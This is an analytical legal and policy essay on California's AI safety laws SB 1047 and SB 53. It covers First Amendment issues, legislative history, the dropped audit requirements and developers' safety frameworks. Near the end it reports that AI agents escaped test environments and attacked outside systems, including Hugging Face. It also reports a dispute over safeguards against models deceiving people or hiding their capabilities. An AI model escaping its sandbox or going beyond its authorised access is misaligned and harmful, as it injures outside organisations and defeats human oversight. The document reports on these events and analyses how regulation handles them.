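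*Cohen* does not settle whether a state can force a company to make promises. The newspapers could have refused Cohen's offer, but a large frontier developer must publish a framework. Minnesota's law also applied to everyone, while SB 53 is specific to AI. California can reply that a developer still decides what to promise on each topic, so the details are largely self-imposed. This argument gets stronger as the legal requirements for the framework get looser.

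The ban on false statements raises a separate First Amendment question. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertisements, so California can penalise a salesperson who invents a safety test. But a chief executive's interview about AI policy may not be commercial speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat every false statement as unprotected, although it left fraud laws alone. Claiming that Larch passed a test it never took looks like fraud if customers rely on the claim. If an executive says that people exaggerate the dangers of AI, that is an opinion, and a court would probably read SB 53 narrowly to avoid penalising it.

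### The argument about code

In 2024, some opponents of SB 1047 made a different First Amendment argument. Chamber of Progress claimed that because programming language is protected speech, the bill imposed a prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before it occurs. The objection was to the bill's restrictions on building and releasing models, not to its paperwork requirements.

Three law professors, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024), argued in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that the First Amendment case against SB 1047 was weak, though they disagreed about whether the bill was good policy.

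The professors first considered a model's weights. Courts have protected some computer code because programmers use it to express ideas. The professors argued that weights rarely express anything, because no human writes them and hardly anyone can read them. SB 1047 would have restricted the release of weights because of what a model could do.

Critics also argued that a model's outputs are speech. The professors answered that a chatbot can state things its maker does not know and its user does not believe, so its output is not necessarily the expression of either. They accepted that the First Amendment gives some protection to tools for expression and to people who want to receive information, and that a ban on AI criticism of the government would be unconstitutional. But they thought courts should review safety rules under a form of intermediate scrutiny, and that SB 1047 would pass. They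 compared the bill to a ban on fires during a drought, which is lawful even though it stops protesters from burning effigies.

Salib and colleagues described the certified safety finding as one of two ways to comply. They imagined California rejecting every certificate without reading it, and thought that would probably be unconstitutional. However, the bill did not give the state the power to reject certificates, and their article did not address whether requiring a company to sign one compels speech. Deciding whether a model's weights and outputs are speech does not settle that question, because an officer's signed assessment of the model's dangers plainly expresses something even if the weights express nothing.

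SB 53 avoids most of the First Amendment argument about code that these opponents had stressed, because it does not prohibit a developer from releasing a model. If a developer promises in its framework not to release a dangerous model, it has largely imposed that restriction on itself. But SB 53 relies more heavily than the earlier bill on the kind of compelled writing that courts have since begun to question.

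### The federal order and SB 53

On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. It also required the Commerce Department to publish a list of burdensome state laws within 90 days, including any that might violate the First Amendment by compelling developers to disclose information.

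That description could cover SB 53, but the signed order did not name it. A draft leaked in November had called SB 53 a burdensome law based on speculation about catastrophic risk. The final version used Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination as its example.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law or decide that it is unconstitutional. The Justice Department would have to persuade a court, citing the same cases a private company would. Under the order, states with laws on the Commerce Department's list could also lose some federal broadband money, which could put pressure on California even if no court rules on the First Amendment question.

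The order left room for some compulsory disclosure, since it called for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The First Amendment limits the federal government too, so a national rule requiring developers to publish risk assessments would raise the same problem as California's.

In their June 2026 review of the field, Sokhansanj and Arnold discussed xAI's suit against AB 2013 but mentioned no suit against SB 53. xAI seems to have treated the two laws differently. The nonprofit's brief cites a frontier AI framework that xAI dated 30 December 2025, the day after it sued over AB 2013 and two days before SB 53 took effect. A company can comply with SB 53 by publishing a framework that contains very little, so it may have less reason to pay for a lawsuit over that law than over one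 that requires it to disclose where its training data came from.

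## Why the design changed between 2024 and 2025

The people behind SB 53 said they chose its design mainly because Newsom's expert group had recommended transparency and the bill's opponents wanted lighter requirements. The Assembly privacy committee's two 2025 analyses of the bill do not mention the First Amendment, so the evidence on whether constitutional concerns caused the redesign is indirect and mixed.

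### What Anthropic asked for in July 2024

Much of SB 53's design appears in a letter Anthropic sent to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July 2024, more than a year before SB 53 passed. Anthropic would not support SB 1047 as it stood, and proposed that each developer publish a safety plan whose contents the state would not prescribe. Before any catastrophe, the state could act only against a developer that failed to publish or follow its plan, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a developer would share liability if its plan fell short of best practice and this had materially contributed to the catastrophe.

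Anthropic mainly objected to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state penalise a company for inadequate precautions before anyone was hurt. Because researchers were still working out the best practices in AI safety, Anthropic saw a substantial risk that the state would require the wrong ones, though it thought such enforcement might suit a mature industry. It also blamed much of the opposition to the bill on provisions that did little to prevent catastrophes, such as rules on the pricing of computing.

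| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047, August 2024 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Let developers decide what their plans contain | No: the measures must meet the duty of reasonable care | Yes, within ten required topics |
| Limit enforcement before harm | Partly: fewer penalties, but court orders remain available | Mostly: penalties for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and broken promises |
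| Share liability when a weak plan contributes to a catastrophe | Largely | No |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | No | Yes, except for imminent dangers |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | No | Yes |
| Remove customer checks by computing clusters | No | Yes |

There is direct evidence that Anthropic influenced the August 2024 amendments. The Los Angeles Times reported that Wiener said they took the company's concerns into account. The evidence for SB 53 is weaker. When the privacy committee added a $100 million revenue threshold in July 2025, it noted that Anthropic had recently mentioned the same figure in describing its own proposal for a transparency law, though the match does not prove influence. The legislature later raised the threshold to $500 million.

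Anthropic's influence does not explain why SB 53 has no duty of care, because the company had called shared liability the core of its proposal. In its August 2024 letter to Newsom, Anthropic warned that if the law required only transparency, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. It also wanted "harder incentives", such as stronger liability or regulation through insurance.

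A year later, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 without them. It praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". That description fits the early drafts of SB 1047 better than the final version, which let developers choose their own methods. Anthropic had thought the final version would probably do more good than harm.

### The pressure behind the August amendments

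Anthropic was among the bill's friendlier critics. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener on 2 August that the bill would hinder investment and weaken the US lead in AI. The House Science Committee Democrats wrote to Newsom on 15 August with "serious concerns", so Wiener also faced opposition from his own party in Congress.

The sponsors' reasons for the amendments are about cost and practicality, and they reflect this pressure. Calvin says that the bill limited civil penalties to cases of harm or imminent risk because stakeholders worried about "premature enforcement", and that it dropped a rule on uniform pricing after feedback from startups and larger companies.

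Anthropic judged the result to be halfway between its own version and the original bill. It still worried that the Attorney General could seek court orders before any harm had occurred, and that state guidance and mandatory audits might together become detailed rules. But it expected these burdens to be manageable if the state applied the law with restraint.

### What the veto explains

In his veto message (Office of the Governor, 2024), Newsom wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He argued that SB 1047 could create a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's "most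 basic functions" whether or not the model was used in a risky setting.

These objections do not readily explain SB 53's design. A bill written to meet them would have covered small models used in hospitals or power stations. SB 53 instead kept the computing threshold and reserved its heaviest duties for companies with high revenue, which arguably made the problem worse. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies quoted the veto message on this point when arguing against SB 53.

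Newsom asked for a law that did more than require disclosure. In the long passages that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reprinted in its July analysis, he wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe, enforceable consequences. He did not criticise the duty of care or the annual statement of compliance in those passages, and he raised no constitutional objection.

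The veto probably mattered more because it left Wiener needing a bill that Newsom would sign. Overriding it would have taken two-thirds of each house, which is 54 votes in the Assembly, and SB 1047 had received 48. Newsom had called for regulation based on "empirical evidence and science", and on the day of the veto he announced that experts would help the state develop it.

The influence of industry lobbying on the veto is harder to establish. CalChamber (2024) thanked Newsom for the veto and said the bill would have stifled innovation. Newsom also mentioned the risk of curtailing innovation, but he could have held that view without being lobbied.

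### The Working Group's case for transparency

The experts became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on 17 June 2025.

Three weeks later, on 8 July, Wiener turned SB 53 into a bill about published safety plans. In his statement in the July analysis, he says the bill draws on the group's recommendations, and the timing supports this.

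The report argues for disclosure because developers know more about their models than anyone else does. It compares them with tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking and cancer. If developers have to publish their risk assessments, officials and outside experts can work from the same evidence. Disclosure also suited Newsom's demand for an empirical basis, because a state can require it before anyone knows which safeguards work, and then use what developers publish to find out.

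However, the group did not think disclosure was enough. A company can reveal only what it has found, and the report argues that developers alone cannot fully understand such a new technology. Outside evaluators are more numerous and varied than a company's staff, and they can be free of commercial ties to it. The report's example is the energy industry, whose internal simulations had predicted lasting environmental damage. Independent experts with access to that work could have given policymakers better evidence.

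The report also claims that disclosure and outside checks would together start a "race to the top", because the public could see which companies had fallen behind. Its supporters call this approach "trust but verify".

The report helps explain why SB 53 became a transparency bill in July 2025, but the idea of a published plan had already appeared in Anthropic's letter and the final SB 1047. The report's contribution was probably political, because Newsom would have found it awkward to veto a bill based on advice he had commissioned.

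Both sides also cited it. The sponsors used its remarks on how developers justify their safety decisions to defend a rule requiring companies to explain why they had released a model. The Chamber's coalition cited its warning that publishing specific vulnerabilities could help attackers.

### Why the bill became weaker in September

The Working Group's advice cannot explain the changes of September 2025, several of which moved the bill away from that advice. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its September analysis that the legislature had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

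The Chamber's coalition had set out its concerns in a letter that the committee printed in July. Several of its requests match what the legislature then did:

- The coalition objected to describing safety plans in "detail", and the final bill asks only how a developer "approaches" each topic.
- It wanted a high-level summary of evaluations in place of the new transparency report, with existing model cards as an acceptable format. The bill now requires large developers to publish summaries and accepts model cards.
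- It called the definitions "vague and contradictory" and asked for simpler terms. The bill merged "dangerous capability" into "catastrophic risk".
- It opposed giving the Attorney General power to change which companies the law covered, and the legislature removed that power.
- It objected to treating contractors as employees in the whistleblower rules, and the bill dropped them.

The coalition did not get everything it requested. It asked for 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, but the September text removed the 30 days that the July text had allowed for a first minor violation. The legislature also refused to base the law on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. Still, the matches between the coalition's requests and the September changes are close, and the committee's explanation makes industry opposition the best-documented cause of those changes.

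The committee also changed how it described the bill. In July it called SB 53 "narrower than its predecessor" and "light-touch". By September it was calling the bill "much narrower" and "very light-touch", and the Assembly's floor analysis, *Senate Third Reading* (2025), repeated those words. In both versions, the committee said that the bill relies on transparency to achieve safety and accountability.

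### Constitutional law and the August 2024 amendments

Wiener announced the August amendments on 15 August 2024, before either Ninth Circuit ruling on compelled reports, so neither ruling can have prompted the changes he announced. The court issued the first, on risk reports in the children's privacy case, on 16 August, and the second, on social media companies' reports, on 4 September.

First Amendment concerns do not appear to have prompted the amendments. Neither Calvin's explanation of the amendments nor either of Anthropic's letters mentions the First Amendment. The amendments also added the duty to publish safety plans, which drafters worried about compelled speech would have had little reason to do. The drafters could already have had such concerns, since a trial judge had blocked the children's privacy law on First Amendment grounds in September 2023.

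Concerns about unclear wording are much easier to find. The Senate Judiciary Committee had called the bill's language arguably too vague in April, and Anthropic complained in July that the new agencies' mandate was "broad yet vague". The August change to reasonable care also made the bill clearer. But a legislator who wanted a clear law would make that change even without fearing a constitutional challenge, and the reasons Calvin gave for it were not constitutional.

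### Constitutional law and SB 53

Both Ninth Circuit rulings had been public for ten months by July 2025, so they could have influenced SB 53. No drafter says they did in the committee's two analyses or in the floor analysis's account of the bill and the arguments over it, and there is no discussion there of compelled speech or of vagueness as a constitutional defect. The July draft contains a constitutional finding, but it concerns the public's right under California's constitution to see official records, a right the bill limited by keeping incident reports confidential.

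Among the opponents' printed letters, Chamber of Progress's complaint about "forced transparency" comes closest to the compelled-speech objection. But the group argued that publication would expose business strategies and help malicious users find weaknesses. The Chamber's coalition similarly compared the cybersecurity disclosures to a bank posting the positions of its cameras online. Chamber of Progress also called the definition of catastrophic risk "vague", but the phrase it quoted, "materially likely", is not in the 8 July definition. It had used the First Amendment against SB 1047 in 2024, so it was generally willing to make constitutional arguments.

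The July amendments are stronger evidence against the theory than this silence. In the social media case, the Ninth Circuit had treated requiring companies to give their reasons as a greater problem than requiring them to disclose their policies. Wiener and the privacy committee then amended SB 53 to require more reasons, the opposite of what drafters guided by the ruling would be expected to do. His 8 July text required a developer to explain a release decision only when the release would pose a catastrophic risk. The committee's amendments, which he accepted, extended this to every new model and also required developers to explain why their evidence supported their conclusions.

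The September amendments removed both explanations, which brought the bill closer to the case law. But the coalition had asked for shorter reports on other grounds, and the committee attributed the changes to the opposition. The rulings may still have influenced the changes, since companies' lawyers may have mentioned them in private and legislators' own legal advice is normally confidential. Constitutional questions are also more likely to come up in the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which had approved the bill by 12 votes to 0, than in the privacy committee. The final design fits parts of the case law, but there is no proof that the case law caused it.

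The Ninth Circuit's objections also don't fully explain the change. SB 53 still requires a company to publish a justification when it changes its framework, and to send the state its assessments of risks from internal use. Drafters who mainly wanted to avoid those objections could have cut both requirements and kept more of SB 1047's rules on conduct, such as the duty to take reasonable care.

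## Outside audits: required, dropped and partly restored

The September 2025 amendments also removed SB 53's only requirement for an outsider to check whether a developer had kept its promises. SB 1047 had contained a similar requirement from June 2024 until the veto.

An audit here means an independent check on whether a company has met its duties. An auditor would check whether the company ran the tests it was supposed to run and acted on the results. In an evaluation, by contrast, outsiders test what a model can do, for example by trying to get help with a pathogen from Larch, the invented model from earlier sections.

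### An auditor who could block a release

Auditors had the most power in the June 2024 version of SB 1047. Starting in 2028, a developer would have needed an auditor's certificate of compliance before using a covered model or making it available to the public, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The Frontier Model Division would have accredited the auditors.

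This gave an auditor's bad findings an immediate consequence, because a developer without a certificate could not release its model. But it also made waiting for an audit expensive. If Larch were ready in March and every accredited firm were busy until June, the company would have to hold the finished model for three months. An auditor would also have to decide whether one serious lapse was enough to stop a release when the client had performed forty other duties properly and was losing money every day.

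### The annual audit in the final bill

In the California Legislature's final text, auditors no longer had this veto, but their work started two years earlier. Every developer of a covered model had to hire an independent auditor each year from 2026. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents and reported on:

- the steps the developer had taken to comply;
- any violations, with recommendations for improvement;
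- the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had enough power to do the job.

The lead auditor had to sign the report and certify the results. The developer then had to publish a copy, and could redact it only to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The Attorney General could ask for the unredacted version.

The final bill required the Government Operations Agency to issue binding rules by 2027 on how auditors worked, including rules to protect their independence, but it did not require the state to accredit them. The first audits were due a year before that deadline, so the first auditors might have had only "best practices for auditors" to guide them, and the field had few established practices.

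An audit report that found problems would have carried no automatic penalty. The Attorney General could have used it to decide what to investigate, and then asked a court to order compliance. The public would also have learned of the problems, unless the company could justify redacting them.

The bill's penalties for auditors were badly drafted. The penalty clause specifically cited the paragraph about publishing the report, which was the developer's job, instead of the next paragraph, which banned lying. A dishonest auditor would probably still have been liable, because the clause also covered intentional or reckless violations of the other paragraphs. A bigger problem was that the $50,000 maximum for a first violation mentioned only the section on computing clusters, so an auditor caught lying once could have argued that the bill set no amount for a first offence. The maximum for a later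 violation was $100,000, with a ceiling of $10 million for related violations.

### The 2030 audits in SB 53

Wiener's text of 8 July 2025 did not require audits. The Assembly privacy committee added an audit requirement later that month, with his agreement. The committee noted that New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill then awaiting the governor's decision, required independent audits. It called this arguably the most significant difference between the two bills, and compared companies that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams.

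From 2030, a large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The audit team would have had to include someone with expertise in corporate compliance and someone with technical expertise in AI safety. The auditor would have reported whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its own safety and security protocol, and where the protocol was too unclear to determine compliance.

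The public would have seen much less of the audit than under SB 1047. The developer would have had to keep the report for five years but not publish it. The auditor would have sent the Attorney General a high-level summary, which would have been exempt from the public records law. The Attorney General's annual report would have given the public only anonymised, combined information.

If an audit revealed a violation, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty. The July text set a maximum of $100,000 for a knowing violation that created no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. For a knowing violation that did create such a risk, the maximum was $1 million the first time and $10 million after that. An auditor who lied faced a penalty of at most $10,000, probably far less than the fee for auditing a frontier developer.

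### Auditing a company against its own words

A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against accounting rules that somebody else wrote. Under SB 53's July text, the developer would have written the rules for its own audit. SB 1047's auditor would have checked compliance with the statute, including the duty of reasonable care. The difference shows in what each auditor could have said about Larch:

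| What the auditor finds | SB 1047, August 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The protocol promises six weeks of outside testing, and the company allowed five | A violation, because the company did not implement its protocol as written | A violation to report, if the auditor considers it substantial |
| The protocol promises whatever tests the staff consider appropriate | A violation, because the requirement is not objective | A passage too unclear to audit |
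| The protocol promises one afternoon of testing, and the company did it | Probably a violation, because this is not reasonable care | Nothing to report |

In the third case, an auditor who judges the company only against its own text would have to report that it had complied, even if the auditor were certain that one afternoon of testing was useless.

But such a finding is also easier to trust, because an auditor can confirm from invoices and access logs that testing lasted five weeks. Two honest auditors could disagree about whether a reasonable company would have tested for longer, which was Anthropic's worry about SB 1047's audits.

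The July text's question about clarity was a clever addition because it would have removed some of the advantage of writing vaguely. It is hard to show that a company has broken a vague promise, but under this clause the company's own auditor would have told the Attorney General that the wording was too vague. The Attorney General could then have argued that the protocol failed the draft's separate requirement of "specific detail". A company could still have passed by clearly promising to do very little.

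### How the clause disappeared

The audit requirement lasted less than two months. The bill's successive digests show that it was gone by the version of 2 September 2025, three days before amendments turned the protocol into a framework. The bill history in the California State Assembly's *Senate Second Reading File* (2025) suggests that a committee removed the requirement while considering bills on the suspense file, where the legislature holds measures that would cost the state money. The committee approved the bill with amendments on 29 August, by 11 votes to 1, and the Assembly amended the bill on 2 September.

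The privacy committee's September analysis lists the removal of audits first among the concessions to the bill's opponents, but it does not identify which opponents had asked for it. The industry letters that the committee printed in July do not explain the change either, because they were about a text that already had no audits. The state's budget is not an obvious reason, since developers would have paid for the audits and the state would mainly have had to read a few summaries a year.

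Other accounts add little about why the audits were dropped. Wiener went through the recent changes at the 11 September hearing without mentioning audits, and no legislator asked about them, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said the final round of amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders. Those negotiations may also explain why the audits were dropped, but that had probably happened in the earlier round. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, OpenAI's complaints about regulation stifling innovation looked even weaker without the audits.

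The San Francisco Public Press reported that the signed version had "stripped mention of third-party auditing". The law still mentions third parties, but only in duties to disclose. A large developer must describe in its framework how it approaches using third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and must summarise in its report on a new model how far outside evaluators were involved. The company behind Larch could write that an outside laboratory had helped with biological testing, without saying that the laboratory had the model for two days or that its contract barred it from publishing the results.

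The July text would also have barred developers from using contracts to stop outside evaluators from reporting concerns about catastrophic risk to the Attorney General. The September analysis describes whistleblower protections only for employees.

A developer can still bind itself to a yearly audit by promising one in its framework, or hire an auditor without promising anything.

Otherwise, the state has to find violations itself. For an earlier version of SB 53, the state's Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight more staff and about $2 million a year, according to a Senate floor analysis. The new staff would be lawyers, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, with some money for outside consultants.

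### Too few auditors, and the wrong paymaster

The most common objection to mandatory audits is that hardly anyone is qualified to do them. Commenters on the Working Group's draft report described an immature field with no agreed standards, in which evaluators struggled to get access to the models. The Assembly privacy committee replied that the 2030 start gave the auditing industry four years to grow, and that governments should help create markets that serve the public when the economy does not produce them.

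This is a reasonable reply, because few people will train for a profession with no clients. A legal requirement would also have helped auditors get access, since developers would have had to hand over the materials. With only about a dozen frameworks to audit, a few competent firms could have covered them all. Those firms might have had more trouble hiring technical staff, because the people best able to audit an AI developer can usually earn more by working for one.

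Capture is a more serious worry, because a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can replace a strict one with a more lenient one. An auditor paid by the developer also lacks the commercial independence that the Working Group had valued in outside evaluators.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) provides good evidence on this from another industry. In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors, many of whom reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In an experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

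This suggests that audits can work if the client doesn't control the auditor. SB 1047's agency might have been able to require something similar under its power to make rules on independence. SB 53's July clause called for an "independent" auditor, but did not define the word or give an agency the power to do so. It is easier to repeat a measurement of chimney smoke than a review of a company's past decisions about a model, although a second auditor could at least check the same records.

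Cost is the weakest of the three objections for the companies that SB 53 covers. A $2 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue 0.4 percent of that revenue, and the biggest developers a much smaller share. The objection had more force against SB 1047, which had no revenue threshold, so a startup that spent most of its money on one large model would also have needed an audit. Companies may also worry less about the fee than about showing their security arrangements to more outsiders who could leak them.

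### SB 813, AB 1405 and Illinois's SB 315

Later proposals address different parts of this problem, and AB 1405 deals with the auditors. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chaired the committee that added audits to SB 53. The 2025 version required AI auditors to enrol with the Government Operations Agency before doing audits the bill covered. The agency would publish information about them and accept complaints of misconduct.

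The bill did not require any developer to hire an auditor. Enrolment was also weaker than the accreditation in SB 1047's June version, because an auditor could join the list without passing a test of competence. The bill set no safety standard, so the law or contract behind each audit determined what the auditor measured and what happened after a bad report. A public register would still make it harder for an auditor with a record of complaints to find new clients unaware of the complaints.

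The 2025 text of SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, would have the Attorney General approve private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. Each would propose its own plan for keeping AI risks acceptable and certify models that met its requirements. Certification was voluntary, but a developer that had it would be in a stronger legal position if sued over an injury or property damage.

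A developer that failed could still have released its model, without that legal advantage. The approved body could also have withdrawn a certificate later, and the Attorney General could have withdrawn his approval of the body. Under SB 813, a private organisation would therefore have set the detailed standard, rather than the developer or the statute, and could have updated it faster than a legislature could. But these organisations might have competed for developers' business, and the easiest way to attract a developer is to ask less of it. Much would have depended on how willing the Attorney General was to withdraw approval from a popular but lenient organisation.

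Illinois's SB 315, from 2026, brings back regular audits starting in 2028, two years before the start date in SB 53's July draft. The largest developers do business in both states, so if an auditor in Illinois found that a company had broken its published framework, California's Attorney General could try to obtain the findings and use them in a case under SB 53.

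## How developers have written, revised and followed their frameworks

By December 2026, eleven months after SB 53 took effect, there were no reports of a penalty or lawsuit under the law itself, although several events could have tested it. Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and OpenAI's agents hacked another company.

### What the companies had promised

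The main developers had safety policies before California required them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. The five versions in this table date from 2025, when the policies were still voluntary.

| Developer and version | One of its thresholds | Rule on release |
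|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | The model significantly helps people with "basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons of mass destruction | Stronger safeguards first |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats | Safeguards first |
| Google, September 2025 | The model's help results in "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Company governance body must accept the safety case |
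| Meta, February 2025 | The model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | "Stop development"; for lesser but significant help, "Do not release" |
| xAI, August 2025 | The model answers "less than 1 out of 20" restricted queries | The model must meet this figure |

xAI's threshold is the easiest to enforce. If a test log showed that a model had answered 3 of 40 restricted queries, anyone could see that it had failed. But a precise threshold can still be lax. The same policy accepted a model that was dishonest in just under half of cases on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

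Anthropic and OpenAI specify who must benefit from the model's help, so they can recruit people with that background and compare how well those people perform with and without the model. Neither company says how large the difference must be. Google's threshold also requires an estimate of expected harm, which depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed, neither of which a trial with volunteers can measure.

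None of the five policies permanently bans a dangerous model. Even Meta's "Do not release" applied only until the company had reduced the risk to a moderate level. Similarly, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI will not release a model rated "high" risk without first putting safeguards in place. In each case the developer decides whether it has met the condition.

Some of the policies' commitments can also depend on what other companies do. OpenAI said in its 2025 version that it "may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it promised to confirm first that the risk had changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Google said in its February 2025 version that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Meta's word "uniquely" may have much the same effect, because once a rival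 releases a model with the same ability, Meta's model is no longer the only one that enables the attack.

These escape clauses matter more under SB 53, which requires a developer that deletes a promise from its framework to publish the change and a justification. If the developer relies on an existing escape clause instead, it can argue that it has changed nothing and so owes the public no explanation, unless the clause itself promises one, as OpenAI's does.

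The most detailed scores for these policies also predate the law. In a 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues scored frameworks on 65 criteria covering how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and govern the whole process. The median framework scored 18 percent. The study is a useful baseline, but it cannot show whether SB 53 has improved the documents. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, one of the choices California makes as it implements the law is how detailed the frameworks should be.

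### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause training more powerful models whenever it could not meet the safety procedures it had set for them. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

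Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a chapter of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. It also provides for a Frontier Safety Roadmap and for Risk Reports, with rules on when outsiders review them and how much access they get. So the company gave up a promise about what it would do and added promises about what it would plan, write and let others read. California made a similar trade between SB 1047 and SB 53.

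GovAI welcomed Anthropic's change with reservations. It thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave commitments in place that it would not follow in practice, but worried that other developers would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. It concluded that whether the change does good depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other developers react.

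SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to justify dropping the pledge. The company calls the Responsible Scaling Policy "voluntary" and publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law. According to Anthropic, the compliance framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the risks of sabotage and loss of control. It sets out capability tiers and explains how the company mitigates risks, protects model weights and handles safety incidents. Much of it is based on practices the company already followed under the older policy.

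The duty to publish changes applies to the compliance framework. If Anthropic had also made a material change to that document on 24 February, it would have had until 26 March to publish the new version and a justification. If the compliance framework had never contained the pledge to pause, Anthropic could drop the pledge from the voluntary policy without telling California. The law's ban on false statements would still prohibit it from telling the public that it would pause in circumstances where it no longer intended to.

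The Attorney General could argue that the voluntary policy is also a frontier AI framework, since SB 53 defines a framework by its content and a policy of this kind seems to fit. Anthropic would answer that the law requires each large developer to have a framework, and that it has published one and named it. Anthropic's answer seems stronger, because if every safety document became binding, developers would have a reason to stop publishing voluntary ones, some of which go further than the law.

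Anthropic has also revised the policy much more often since February. The changelog in the July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, then five between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A reader who wants to know what Anthropic had promised on a particular day in spring 2026 has to find the right version of two documents. Frequent updates may still be sensible in a field that moves this fast, and some may only correct details.

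### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a developer had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. Five days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had released the model without safeguards required by OpenAI's own framework.

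The dispute depends on the difference between a user misusing a model and a model misbehaving on its own. OpenAI had taken steps against misuse. *Cyber Safety*, its page for software developers, says the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials. Automated monitors also look for suspicious activity and divert high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber abilities.

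The Midas Project was complaining about the other kind of safeguard in OpenAI's framework, which is meant to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group said that the "High" rating in cybersecurity triggered these measures and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without human direction. The company also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report it released with the model.

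This concession helps the Midas Project, because if a court applied the contract rule on unclear wording, it would read the ambiguity against OpenAI. A clarification released on the same day as the model is also weak evidence of what the framework meant before. And if the safety report narrowed the promise rather than explaining what it had always meant, OpenAI had arguably modified its framework and owed the public a justification.

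OpenAI might also have argued in its defence that the framework did not yet require any High safeguards. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says that OpenAI does not have "definitive evidence" that the model reaches the High threshold and applied the rating as a precaution. But the same passage says that OpenAI was "activating the associated safeguards". If the framework associates the disputed measures with a High rating, that sentence could itself be a misleading statement about compliance, and OpenAI would probably rely on the defence for honest and reasonable statements.

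A court could reasonably decide this case either way, and no official decision has become public. The complaint shows one part of the law working as its supporters hoped. Within days, and without a leak or a subpoena, outsiders could compare a company's promises with its description of a release and ask about the differences, though they could not make anyone answer.

### Did the Hugging Face attack have to be reported?

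Much more serious events followed in the summer. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from testing and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. About 700 agents allegedly took part, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken out of test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations.

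SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that the state said an attack by hundreds of escaped agents did not meet the threshold.

The definition explains why. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
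- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
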